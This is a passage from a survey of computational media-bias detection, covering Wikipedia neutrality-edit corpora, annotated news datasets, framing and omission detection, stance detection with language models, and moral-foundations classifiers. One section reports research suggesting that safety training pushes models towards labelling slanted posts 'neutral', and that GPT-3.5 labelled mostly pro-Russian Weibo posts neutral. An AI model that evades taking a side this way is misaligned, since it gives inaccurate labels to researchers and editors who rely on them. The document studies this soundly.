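The list *v*, also learned in training, marks words to change. If the tagger gives "axed" a probability of 0.9 and "company" 0.02, the system adds nearly all of *v* to "axed" and almost none to "company". Training also gives 1.3 times the normal weight to words that appear only in the neutral version, so the program doesn't just learn to copy its input.

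Their other system has no tagger. BERT reads the sentence and a second program writes the neutral version directly, which makes the system simpler to train but harder to inspect. The researchers trained and tested both systems on the pairs with a single changed word. Online workers then compared original and rewritten sentences without knowing which was which. They rated the change in bias from −2 to 2, where negative numbers mean less bias, and the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

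| Who or what made the change | Same wording as the editor's | Change in bias | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger that deletes the word it flags | 38.2% | −0.32 | 1.11 |
| Two-stage system | 45.8% | −0.47 | 1.00 |
| One-stage system | 44.9% | −0.42 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | −0.55 | 1.13 |

The editors' versions reduced bias most and changed the meaning most, which fits the view that neutral wording often loses some content. But simple deletion also changed the meaning a good deal, and it removed less bias. All the reductions were modest for a scale that runs to −2.

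The share of exact matches understates how well the systems did. In a sample of 50 errors, 42% were changes that differed from the editor's, and four-fifths of those still neutralized the sentence. In another 38%, the systems changed nothing. They often deleted a word when they should have found a better one, and their replacements could be clumsy. Where one editor changed a man's "exploitation of leased labor" to his "use" of it, the program wrote "his actions of leased labor". Users of the two-stage system can also choose which word to target. When the researchers selected "massacre" in a sentence about the Lapa massacre, the program replaced it with "incident", which removes the condemnation but also the fact that people were killed.

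The systems worked less consistently outside Wikipedia. The two-stage system reduced rated bias by 0.51 to 0.56 on partisan books, news headlines and speeches by Donald Trump. The one-stage system had a clear effect only on headlines, where it changed "Zuckerberg claims" to "Zuckerberg says".

The tagger found the word the editor had changed in 75.9% of test sentences, compared with 54.3% for online workers. The older method of Recasens and colleagues, retrained on the new corpus, reached 61.7%. BERT alone reached 74.4%, so the hand-made word lists and topic labels added little. The tagger was trained on more than 50,000 examples of what Wikipedia editors change, whereas the workers had seen a definition and a few sample sentences, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better than people at recognizing bias.

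Later researchers have used the corpus to test general-purpose language models. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Seeing Like an AI*, and note that the corpus covers only the part of NPOV that concerns biased language. Johnson and colleagues consider programs trained on such edits a good fit for Wikipedia but warn against using them to compare Wikipedia with other kinds of text. An encyclopedia has its own style, and a program may classify a difference in style as a difference in neutrality.

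### Trained readers and the news

Programs also need examples from news, but newspapers rarely publish a sentence's editing history. Researchers therefore pay people to label news sentences, and the labels depend heavily on who assigns them. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) compared labels from ordinary online workers with labels from people they had trained.

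BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts) contains 3,700 sentences on controversial topics from 14 American news platforms. The experts were master's students with high grades, not journalists or linguists. They received detailed guidelines, met weekly for the first three weeks to discuss their labels, and had to explain their decisions. They marked the biased words in each sentence, then labelled the sentence as biased or unbiased and, separately, as opinionated, factual or mixed.

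Spinde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators. On the 1,700 sentences that both groups labelled, agreement about bias was 0.39 among the students and 0.21 among the online workers. The workers also called 60% of the sentences biased, compared with 44% for the students, and marked more than twice as many words. Training appears to make people more consistent and more cautious. But the students weren't necessarily right wherever the groups differed, because people who discuss their decisions every week tend to adopt the same conventions.

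Across all 3,700 sentences, five students agreed more about whether a sentence was opinionated or factual (an agreement score of 0.60) than about whether it used biased wording (0.40).

The best program trained on BABE reached an F1 of 0.804, while an older method based on word lists and grammar scored 0.569. The best program was a version of BERT first trained on about 129,000 headlines that no one had read for bias. Headlines from partisan outlets were labelled biased, and those from outlets with high journalistic standards were labelled neutral. This extra training helped little, since BERT scored 0.789 without it and the margin of error was about as large as the difference. The F1 scores measure agreement with the majority vote of students who often disagreed with one another.

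### Subjective or objective?

Some related research classifies sentences by whether they express the author's own view, rather than by whether they are biased. In CheckThat! Lab (2025), a competition for fact-checking technology, teams built programs that label news sentences "subjective" if they express such a view and "objective" if they do not. The labels are meant to help fact-checkers, who can verify factual claims more readily than opinions. The lab ran this task from 2023 to 2025 and set different ones in 2026, so the 2025 results are the latest.

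The English training sentences came from *A Corpus for Sentence-level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023), which contains 638 objective and 411 subjective sentences on controversial topics. Its guidelines do not depend on cues specific to one language, so annotators could apply them to other languages. In 2025 the lab tested eight languages separately, four of them without training examples. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity in News* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for subjective and objective sentences. The organizers supplied a simple program as the baseline.

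| Language | Training examples | Winning team | Best F1 | Baseline | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | SmolLab_SEU | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Romanian | No | QU-NLP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Italian | Yes | XplaiNLP | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| English | Yes | QU-NLP | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Polish | No | CEA-LIST | 0.69 | 0.57 | One annotator |
| Arabic | Yes | CEA-LIST | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
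| Ukrainian | No | CSECU-Learners | 0.64 | 0.63 | One annotator |
| Greek | No | AI Wizards | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Most teams further trained BERT or one of its successors on the labelled sentences. SmolLab_SEU used versions built for German. QU-NLP combined such a model with statistics about word frequency and other linguistic features. CEA-LIST won in Arabic by pooling the answers of several models. It also tried larger language models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, by showing them examples and having them debate the label. XplaiNLP's models included OpenAI's o3-mini and relatives of BERT. AI Wizards adjusted the probability threshold above which its program labelled a sentence subjective. TIFIN INDIA won a separate mixed-language track with an F1 of 0.76 by averaging the probabilities from several models.

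The table is a poor guide to which languages are hardest, because the test sets differ in size, source and balance. Greek had 236 objective sentences and only 48 subjective ones, so a program that labeled every sentence "objective" would have scored about 0.45, above the baseline and close to the winning score. In Polish and Ukrainian, one person's labels were used as the right answers, so the scores partly measure how well a program matched that person's judgment.

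### Why subjectivity is not evaluation

A program that looks for phrases of belief, such as "I think", would flag "I think it is Tuesday", which doesn't call anything good or bad. It would miss "The dismissals were cruel", which makes a moral judgment without marking it as someone's opinion. Annotators following the CheckThat! definition might well call both sentences subjective, but that label would not show which one contains a moral judgment.

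The lab's own examples show the same mismatch. The English sentence "But the state's budget is nothing like a credit card" is labelled subjective, though its author is rejecting a comparison, not praising or criticizing the budget. The labels on two Ukrainian examples are harder to reconcile, because both sentences attribute a negative assessment to a politician. The one saying that a vice-chancellor believes European regulation is failing at a task is labelled subjective, while the one quoting Trump as saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration is labelled objective.

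Wikipedia's neutrality edits also include changes that don't remove praise or blame. For example, changing "his" to "their" in a sentence about programmers removes an assumption about gender, and deleting "possibly" makes a claim more definite. Changing "murdered" to "killed" does remove a moral judgment, but Recasens and colleagues classed it as epistemological bias. They observe that subjectivity is closely linked to framing bias but not to epistemological bias, so a program trained to find subjective sentences could easily miss "murdered".

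The usual labels therefore aren't interchangeable. A program with an F1 of 0.8 for subjective sentences may do much worse at finding moral judgments, and one that reliably finds the words Wikipedia editors change will also flag verbs that cast doubt and gendered pronouns. To measure how well either program detects evaluation, researchers would need sentences that annotators had labelled for evaluation.

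## How do programs detect framing and selective emphasis?

A program trained on Wikipedia neutrality edits will probably miss the slant in "Days before Christmas, the company dismissed 300 employees," because the slant comes from the choice of detail and the sentence contains no word that an editor would be likely to replace. To train a program to find this kind of slant, researchers first need a definition of framing that annotators can apply, and many start from Robert Entman's.

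In *Framing*, Entman (1993) describes a frame as making some aspects of a situation more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can serve one or more of four functions, which are to define a problem, explain its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His main example is the "cold war" frame, in which American news outlets presented foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. The table applies the four functions to the company's dismissals, with some invented details added.

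| Function | Frame critical of the company | Frame sympathetic to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Define a problem | Three hundred households have lost a wage. | A large employer was running out of money. |
| Name a cause | Managers expanded too fast. | Energy prices doubled. |
| Make a moral judgment | The company betrayed loyal staff. | The company did right by the 1,700 who remain. |
| Recommend a remedy | The law should require longer notice. | The government should cut energy taxes. |

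Only the third row contains moral evaluation. The first two rows contain claims that could be true or false, and someone can favour longer notice periods without thinking that this company did wrong. But the other functions can still lead readers to a moral judgement. Entman notes that the costs and benefits in a frame are usually measured by common cultural values, and a reader who learns that managers expanded too fast will probably blame them. A frame need not perform all four functions, and many sentences perform none.

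In the best-known framing experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. Kunjar, Hasegawa Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, call this equivalency framing and distinguish it from emphasis framing, which stresses different facts. For example, "Smoking risks your personal health" and "Second-hand smoke risks your family's health" make different claims. News slant relies mostly on emphasis, so a program usually has no equivalent sentence to compare.

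Entman also criticizes researchers who count a text's positive and negative statements and treat the balance as its message, because a statement in the headline matters more than one near the end. Omissions matter too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two options, war soon or sanctions with war likely later. Reporters could cover both sides of that debate fairly and still leave out a third option, negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

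### Fifteen angles on an issue

Social scientists traditionally draw up a new list of frames for each issue, which makes it hard to compare one issue with another. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, instead used 15 general categories meant to fit any policy debate:

- economic
- capacity and resources
- morality
- fairness and equality
- legality
- policy prescription and evaluation
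- crime and punishment
- security and defence
- health and safety
- quality of life
- cultural identity
- public opinion
- political
- external regulation and reputation
- other

They applied these categories to articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 American newspapers, mostly published between 1990 and 2012. Nineteen undergraduates labelled the articles. For each one, they noted every category present, highlighted the passages that prompted each label, and chose one primary frame. In the first of three stages, most articles had a single annotator, who received little feedback. In the second, at least two people read each article, and weekly meetings covered the categories that annotators most often confused. In the third, pairs who disagreed about an article's primary frame met to try to resolve the disagreement.

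Agreement on the primary frame of immigration articles was significantly higher in the third stage than in the first, although only one annotator had worked on both. Agreement on the highlighted passages stayed low, averaging 0.23 for smoking, 0.16 and then 0.20 for immigration, and 0.08 for same-sex marriage on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. This measure is harsh because the penalty for a mismatch is the square of its length. In one editorial, two annotators both highlighted a reference to cultural identity, but one included 50 more characters, which resulted in a penalty of 2,500. They also disagreed about the frame of the opening paragraph, on critics of illegal immigration, which one labelled policy prescription and the other public opinion. Card and colleagues regard much of this disagreement as legitimate, since different readers can see different frames in the same text.

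These labels record which aspect of an issue a passage discusses, not what the writer thinks of it. Both annotators of that editorial correctly put "economic" on a neutral sentence reporting that some economists think immigrants bring a net gain and others a net loss. An article labelled "security and defence" could warn of a threat at the border or argue that politicians have exaggerated it. Even "morality" covers any religious or ethical implications, so it fits a bishop's attack on same-sex marriage, another bishop's defence of it, and a neutral report of their argument. Card and colleagues distinguish framing from taking a position for or against, because advocates and opponents of same-sex marriage may both want people to see it as a legal question.

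*Decoding News Narratives* (Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi, 2024) repeats an earlier criticism that such broad categories confuse a text's topic with its frame. The categories are still useful for comparing emphasis. If one newspaper covers immigration mainly as a crime issue and another mainly as an economic one, their readers will have different things in mind when they judge immigration, though the labels alone don't show what those judgments will be.

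SemEval-2023 Task 3, a competition organized by Jakub Piskorski and colleagues, applied the same set of categories to news in nine languages, including Georgian, Greek and Russian. The articles covered subjects such as COVID-19, abortion law, migration and the war in Ukraine. Teams also built programs to identify persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to fear. A persuasion label is better evidence of slant than a frame label, because it describes how a passage tries to influence readers. But a passage can use these techniques without making a moral judgment, as in "Prices will ruin you by spring", which appeals to fear without calling anyone's conduct wrong.

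### Slant made of facts

Fan and colleagues designed BASIL, a corpus of American news, to record whom each slanted passage helps or harms. They chose ten events for each year from 2010 to 2019 and had annotators read three outlets' reports on each event together, without knowing which outlet had published each one. Annotators first rated their own feelings towards the main people in the story, and later noted whether each slanted passage helped or harmed its target directly or through someone else. Criticism of "the Trump Administration", for example, also reflects indirectly on Donald Trump.

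In the corpus, lexical bias is slant by wording, and informational bias is slant by choice of facts. Informational bias is much more common, and covers tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' feelings about someone in the news. For example, *The Huffington Post* wrote that Democrats wanted access to a report on Russian election interference "before President Donald Trump has a chance to interfere". The clause presents a guess about Trump's future conduct as a fact, though none of its words is abusive. According to *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), about 20% of the corpus's sentences contain lexical or informational bias.

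Lexical bias was concentrated in the first quarter of articles, perhaps because writers use colourful language to attract readers. Informational bias was spread evenly throughout, so a program that reads only the opening will miss most of it.

Fan and colleagues trained BERT to flag biased sentences one at a time, since most of the articles were too long for it to process whole. It scored an F1 of 0.43 for informational bias and 0.31 for lexical bias. The higher score for informational bias is surprising, but BERT had far more examples of it to learn from. When it had to mark the exact words, it did better on lexical bias (0.26) than on informational bias (0.19). All four scores are low. A simple rule that picked the four sentences in each article with the most unusual content scored 0.26 for informational bias, which suggests that much of this slant consists of details that stand out from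 the rest of the story.

Whether a detail is slanted depends on the rest of the article and on rival reports, but it can also depend on the reader. Fan and colleagues found that annotators sometimes marked the mention of a policy they disliked as negative bias. For instance, a liberal annotator might see a descriptive statement that a politician supports an anti-abortion law as damaging, while a conservative reader might see it as favourable, because each judges the law by their own values.

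### Finding what an article leaves out

Annotators can't highlight an omission, because the missing facts aren't in the text. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* defines omission as leaving out important facts that a reasonable reader would need to interpret the main claim fairly. One of its examples is an article reporting that crime in a district rose by 15% without mentioning that the police had started counting incidents differently.

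The usual place to look for a missing fact is other coverage of the same event. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, built a program that does this in five steps:

1. Group articles from different outlets by event, using the similarity of their headlines and opening paragraphs.
2. Split the articles into sentences and pool all the sentences about each event.
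3. Score each sentence for its importance to the event, using a separate news report as context.
4. Search every article for a sentence close in meaning to each important one.
5. Record an omission wherever there is no match.

In symbols, *cᵢ* = *Iₑ* − *dᵢ*, where *Iₑ* is the set of important statements about event *e*, *dᵢ* is the set of statements in article *i*, and *cᵢ* is the set of important statements the article omits. If the important facts about the dismissals are the number of people dismissed, the two years of losses and the six months' severance pay, an article that gives only the first two omits the severance pay.

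For the third step, a professor and nine doctoral students judged how important statements were to 82 controversial events, after reading a report from an outlet with little political slant. BERT classified 62% of test statements correctly from the statement alone and 85% when it also had the first 100 words of a neutral report. The best program, Longformer, a relative of BERT that can process longer texts, reached an F1 of 0.887. The test was easier than real use because Jaradat and colleagues had discarded statements on which fewer than 75% of annotators agreed.

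That score is only for judging importance. To test the whole procedure for finding omissions, Jaradat and colleagues ran it on 2,453 events and compared each outlet's average number of omissions with published ratings of its political bias. The correlations were weak, at 0.28 with one set of ratings and 0.32 with another, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Outlets rated "left" averaged 15.1 omissions, while those rated "right" averaged 8.9, close to the 8.4 average for the only two outlets rated as centre. The ratings also cover slanted wording and other kinds of bias, so even a perfect omission detector might not match them closely.

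The matching step can report omissions that aren't there and miss real ones. If the program requires very similar sentences, it may not match "a payment worth half a year's salary" with "six months' pay". If it is too lenient, it may accept "six months' notice" as a match. It may also report a false omission when an outlet puts the severance pay in a second article that the program has assigned to another event, or spreads the information over two sentences. Even a real omission need not be slanted, since a short report leaves out a lot, and the program doesn't check whom each omission favours.

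*Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) compares which stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in the event, each report includes, rather than individual facts. A report has an omission if it leaves out the dismissed employees when other reports include them. This is easier to check, but it would miss the omission of the severance pay from any article that covers both the employees and the company. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *What's in the News?*, propose tracing text that articles reuse to study together what outlets include, what they omit and which sources they choose.

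All these methods miss a fact that every outlet omits, such as the police's new way of counting if no reporter noticed it. *NewsLens* (2026) tries to find such omissions with several language-model agents, programs that each handle part of the analysis. Some analyze the news from a "progressive" or "conservative" viewpoint, and the system then lists what each viewpoint leaves out and what both leave out. For articles about Kashmir, the shared omissions consistently included independent verification of casualty figures and the prospects for a long-term diplomatic settlement. These are useful points for an editor to ask about, but they are a model's suggestions rather than facts found in another source. Perhaps nobody had verified the casualty figures when the articles appeared.

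Comparing accounts also requires judgment, because someone has to decide which facts are important. Jaradat and colleagues' best program was 90% correct when it only had to separate "very important" statements from everything else, but 73% correct when it had to sort statements into "very important", "kind of important" and "not very important".

### Asking a language model for the frame

Researchers can now describe framing in a prompt instead of training a program on thousands of labelled articles. *Framing the News* (2023), an early test, had GPT-3.5 sort European headlines about opposition to COVID-19 vaccines into six categories. Its answers matched the human labels 72% of the time after further training on labelled headlines, but 49% of the time with prompts alone. The 49% understates how often its answers were reasonable, because human annotators accepted many of the differing answers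 as valid.

Pastorino and colleagues gave three models the simpler task of deciding whether a headline was framed. Their main test used 2,594 headlines about gun violence in the United States from an existing corpus. They also collected 157 headlines on varied subjects, which an expert labelled. They then reviewed 1,300 of the gun headlines by hand and picked out 134 clear cases and 134 contested ones, where the right label was doubtful. The table shows each model's accuracy. For the full set of gun headlines, it gives each model's best result with any prompt in the main comparison.

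| Headlines | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun violence, all | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Gun violence, clear cases | 78% | 70% | 75% |
| Gun violence, contested cases | 20% | 39% | 28% |
| Varied subjects, expert labels | 80% | 71% | 73% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the full set, so 20% on the contested cases looks very poor, but this is partly due to the labels. The original annotators had marked which of nine aspects of the gun debate a headline concerned, such as politics, mental health or economic consequences. Pastorino and colleagues counted any marked headline as framed, which again treats a topic as a frame. For example, "Shopify bans sale of certain firearms, accessories" counted as framed, although it simply reports a decision. All three models gave the same answer on 47% of the contested headlines, and that answer usually contradicted the original label.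 Pastorino and colleagues suggest using such agreement to find labels that people should check.

The 80% on varied subjects is better evidence, but it may overstate the models' ability. The framed headlines came from a website that collects examples of framing, which is likely to include conspicuous cases, and the unframed ones came from ordinary news outlets. A smaller model trained on the gun headlines scored 79% on them but only 69% on the varied set, so what it had learned did not transfer well.

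GPT-4 often mistook emotion for framing, although a plain report of a sad event can also be moving. It classified the headline "This list of lives lost in mass shootings grows longer ..." as framed because it evoked empathy and sadness, whereas the original label and the other two models' answers were "not framed." GPT-4's performance also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Pastorino and colleagues rephrased a prompt that gave no definition of framing, GPT-4's F1 for framed headlines fell from 0.65 to 0.47. When the prompt included a definition, rephrasing lowered it from 0.65 to 0.57.

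*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measures how often AI-written news summaries contain framing by having GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo vote on whether one-sentence summaries are framed. On 320 summaries that an expert had also labelled, the majority vote agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.616. The expert agreed with 78% of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16% of the summaries labelled "not framed". The vote is accurate enough to estimate the rate of framing across thousands of summaries, if researchers correct for the errors, but not to judge a single text. The paper's definition of framing includes moral attribution along with selective emphasis, evaluative wording and claims about causes, so a "framed" label doesn't show whether a summary makes a moral judgment.

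Kunjar and colleagues tested language models on a harder task, detecting seven frames specific to American coverage of the 2022 mpox outbreak. Two of the researchers read the coverage and defined the frames, describing each by Entman's four functions. They then labelled 100 articles for the presence of each frame and, after two rounds, agreed with a kappa of 0.84. Generative language models consistently did worse than these human coders, and sometimes worse than smaller models trained on labelled articles. The comparison favours the humans, because one coder's labels served as the correct answers and the other had helped write the definitions.

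The models in these comparisons with experts are also much weaker than those available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models would still face the same problem with the labels, because Kunjar and colleagues told coders to look for explicitly stated frames and not to rely on connotations, in order to improve consistency. A model could match those coders on every article and still fail to detect that "days before Christmas" makes a company look heartless.

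## How do programs detect stance and moral judgment?

In stance detection, researchers name a target, such as a politician, a policy or a company, and a program classifies a text as for it, against it or neither. The program predicts what a reader would conclude, so unlike the programs described so far, it doesn't have to locate the word, frame or omission that causes the slant. If most readers of "Days before Christmas, the company dismissed 300 employees" infer that the writer is against the company, the right label is "against", whichever detail gave them that impression.

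### For, against or neither

*SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) gave stance detection its usual form in a competition using 4,870 English tweets. The tweets concerned six targets: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion, and Donald Trump. At least eight people judged whether each tweet's author probably supported the target, opposed it or was neutral, or whether the tweet gave no clue. The organizers kept only tweets on which at least 60% of these readers agreed.

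Readers chose "neutral" for fewer than 1% of the tweets. One example is "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses." Because neutral tweets were so rare, the organizers merged "neutral" and "no clue" into one label, "neither". That label therefore usually means that readers couldn't tell what the author thought, not that the author was impartial.

A tweet can express a stance on a target without mentioning it. About 65% of the abortion tweets contain none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice". "The pregnant are more than walking incubators, and have rights!" counts as support for legalizing abortion, and it would count as opposition if the target were the pro-life movement. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" counts as opposition to Trump, although it names and praises only Bush.

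The labels do not separate a writer's own view from one the writer passes on. Under the competition's rules, a tweet that echoes someone else's opposition counts as "against". So "Former employees called the company's handling of the dismissals cruel" could count as against the company, even though it describes what the employees said. The same problem can arise when researchers apply stance labels to AI-written text, as they did in a Swedish study.

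### Stance and sentiment

Many social scientists have used sentiment, the positive or negative feeling in a text, as a substitute for stance. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) shows that this causes errors because a text's sentiment can differ from its stance. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" expresses positive sentiment but opposes Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" supports Biden without expressing any feeling or calling anyone good or bad, and the writer may be enthusiastic about him or may just dislike the alternative more.

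Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, tested how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They had people label the competition's tweets on the first five targets for positive or negative language. They then scored a hypothetical program that knew all these labels and converted them to stances in whichever way worked best for each target. It scored 0.53 across the five targets, measured as the average of the F1 for "for" and the F1 for "against". Always guessing the most common stance on a target scored 0.40, and a simple classifier trained on sequences of words and letters scored 0.58.

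The averages combine very different results. Perfect knowledge of sentiment scored slightly higher than the classifier on Clinton (0.62 to 0.59) but much lower on abortion (0.41 to 0.66). People on both sides of the abortion debate use angry language, so the anger doesn't reveal which side they are on. The best version of the classifier scored 0.63 on tweets that gave an opinion of the target itself, but only 0.38 on tweets about someone or something else, like the one praising Jeb Bush.

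### Three ways to detect stance

The simple classifier needed labelled tweets about each target. To handle a new target, a program has to learn how a text relates to a target in general. Augenstein, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Stance Detection with Bidirectional Conditional Encoding*, built one from two neural networks that read a word at a time and keep a running summary as a list of numbers:

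1. One network reads the target, such as "Donald Trump".
2. The other starts from the resulting summary, instead of from zero, and reads the tweet.
3. A final layer turns the last summary, *h*, into a score for each of the three labels, tanh(*W*·*h*), where training sets the weights *W*.

The program can thus interpret each word of the tweet in light of the target. This matters because a tweet calling Trump the only honest voice in the Republican Party is for Trump but, by implication, against Clinton. Augenstein and colleagues trained several versions on the other five targets and tested them on Trump. A version that did not use the target scored 0.40, and one that read the target and tweet separately before combining them scored 0.42. A version that began reading the tweet from its summary of the target scored 0.47, and reading in both directions raised the score to 0.49. These scores are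 low, but the gains show that the program has to use the target while it reads the tweet, rather than process the two separately.

Another approach treats the task as entailment. Stance researchers say a text entails a statement if a reader would infer that the statement is most likely true, which is a looser definition than philosophers use. The researcher writes one statement for each label, such as "The author supports the company" and "The author opposes the company". A program already trained on many pairs of texts and statements then scores how strongly the text entails each one. *NewsClaims* (2021) uses this method to decide whether a speaker affirms or refutes a claim, choosing the statement with the higher score.

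An entailment program needs no new training for each target, but it relies on a plain reading of the text and often lacks background knowledge. In Burnham's tests on texts about Trump, the entailment program lost more accuracy than the alternatives when a text did not name him. People struggle with such texts too. Two tweets in the 2016 competition supported the television network Univision, but one is labeled "against Trump" and the other "neither". Burnham suggests that only some of the readers who labeled them knew about Trump's dispute with the network.

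The third method is to prompt a language model with the text, the target and definitions of the labels. Some systems split the work into several prompts. *MSME* (2025), which combines several stages and "experts", scored 0.75 on the 2016 tweets with GPT-3.5 and 0.78 with DeepSeek-R1, without training on labelled examples. The best scores in the original competition were 0.68 on the five targets with training examples and 0.56 on Trump, for whom the organizers supplied none.

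### Scores on new targets

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results. They come from VAST, an English collection that mixes targets from its training data with new ones, and from a collection of Chinese conversations in which every test target is new. The scores average F1 across all three labels, so they are not directly comparable with those above. Jev is a specialized model that only chooses from a fixed list of options. The last row shows a small model that Li and colleagues trained further on each collection.

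| Model | English texts, some new targets | Chinese conversations, all new targets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Jev | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The best program in the paper that introduced the Chinese collection scored 0.44, much lower than GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. These two models might score even higher under other conditions, because Li and colleagues switched off their step-by-step reasoning and gave them many texts at once.

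GPT-5.6 had much more trouble deciding whether a text takes a side than deciding which side it takes. It mislabelled about 655 of the 2,584 conversations, but it confused support with opposition in only 35. In nearly all the other errors, it either found a stance where the annotators saw none or missed one they did see.

### Do models lean towards "neutral"?

Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful or offensive answers, may also push them to label a text neutral rather than say it takes sides. In earlier work, they collected more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-3.5 labelled most of the posts neutral, but experts on the subject found that most were pro-Russian.

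Rogers and Zhang then gave the same posts and prompt to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B. An earlier test had measured how cautious these models were by counting how often each refused to complete prompts inviting a stereotype, such as "why do older men". Llama 2 was the most cautious, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral, and the more cautious the model, the more posts it labelled neutral.

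This is weak evidence about safety training. The differences in labelling were small, even though Falcon often completed the stereotype prompts offensively and Llama 2 usually refused. Four models would fall into a matching order by chance one time in 24. These four also differ in their training data and probably in how well they read Chinese. Rogers and Zhang did not compare one model before and after safety training, which would be a direct test. All five models are several years old.

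The expert labels are also open to question. The experts corrected GPT-3.5's labels instead of labeling the posts from scratch, so they had seen the model's answers. They changed one label from neutral to pro-Russian for a post reporting that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. That claim is descriptive, and the prompt defined neutral posts as those that give factual updates without assigning blame. The experts had good reason to see the post as part of a pattern of posts attacking sanctions, but GPT-3.5 had followed its instructions. Some of the apparent bias is therefore a disagreement about whether selective emphasis counts as taking a side.

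Models may also choose "neutral" because a text is hard to interpret. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, had GPT-4o-mini rate the 2016 tweets from 0 to 4 on seven sources of difficulty, such as an unnamed target, indirect expression and the need for background knowledge. They combined the ratings into an index from 0 to 1:

difficulty = 0.65 × (average rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)

The highest rating has its own term because a single severe obstacle can make a tweet hard to label. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the tweets for stance, it answered "neither" for 1.2% of those with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.2 and for 75% of those above 0.8, though many of the hard tweets did take a side. On easy tweets it made the opposite mistake and chose "against" too often. GPT-4o made that mistake less often but answered "neither" even more often on hard tweets. Niu and Zhang tried 15 remedies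 on the hard tweets, including worked examples, retrieved background information and debates between models, but these mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

A general reluctance to take sides would not explain the excess of "against" labels on easy tweets. The Weibo posts often relied on implication, so their difficulty could explain much of what Rogers and Zhang found.

### Moral foundations

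A stance label doesn't show whether a judgment is moral, since someone can oppose a tax simply because it would raise little money. Most programs that look for moral content rely on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004. According to this theory, people's moral judgments draw on a few basic concerns, each with a positive and a negative side. The examples in the table are invented.

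| Foundation | Example |
|---|---|
| Care / harm | The dismissals caused needless suffering. |
| Fairness / cheating | It was unfair that the managers kept their bonuses. |
| Loyalty / betrayal | The company betrayed people who had stood by it. |
| Authority / subversion | Employees should respect the board's decision. |
| Sanctity / degradation | Christmas is sacred, and the company defiled it. |

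The earliest programs counted words from a list. The *Moral Foundations Dictionary* (2009) assigns words to moral foundations, and a later version drew on passages that hundreds of online workers had marked. Word lists take little computation and are easy to inspect, but they are inaccurate because moral words also occur in plain description, as "harm" may in "The report measured harm to fish stocks."

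Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks on posts that people labelled for each foundation. These classifiers are more accurate but do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to find moral content in Reddit comments, and it missed 22% of the comments that contained it. When they trained it on tweets instead, it missed 31%.

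### Two comparisons that seem to conflict

Skórski and Landowska also compared DeBERTa with general-purpose language models. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of comments without the human label that the program flagged, and the miss rate is the share of comments with the label that it did not flag. Claude Sonnet 3.7 received either a simple prompt or a longer one that urged it to find more.

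| Reddit comments | DeBERTa | Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | Sonnet 3.7, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any foundation: false alarms | 22.5% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| Any foundation: misses | 22.1% | 18.4% | 1.7% |
| Loyalty: false alarms | 19.4% | 9.1% | 34.8% |
| Loyalty: misses | 20.2% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Sanctity: false alarms | 29.3% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Sanctity: misses | 13.1% | 69.5% | 43.0% |

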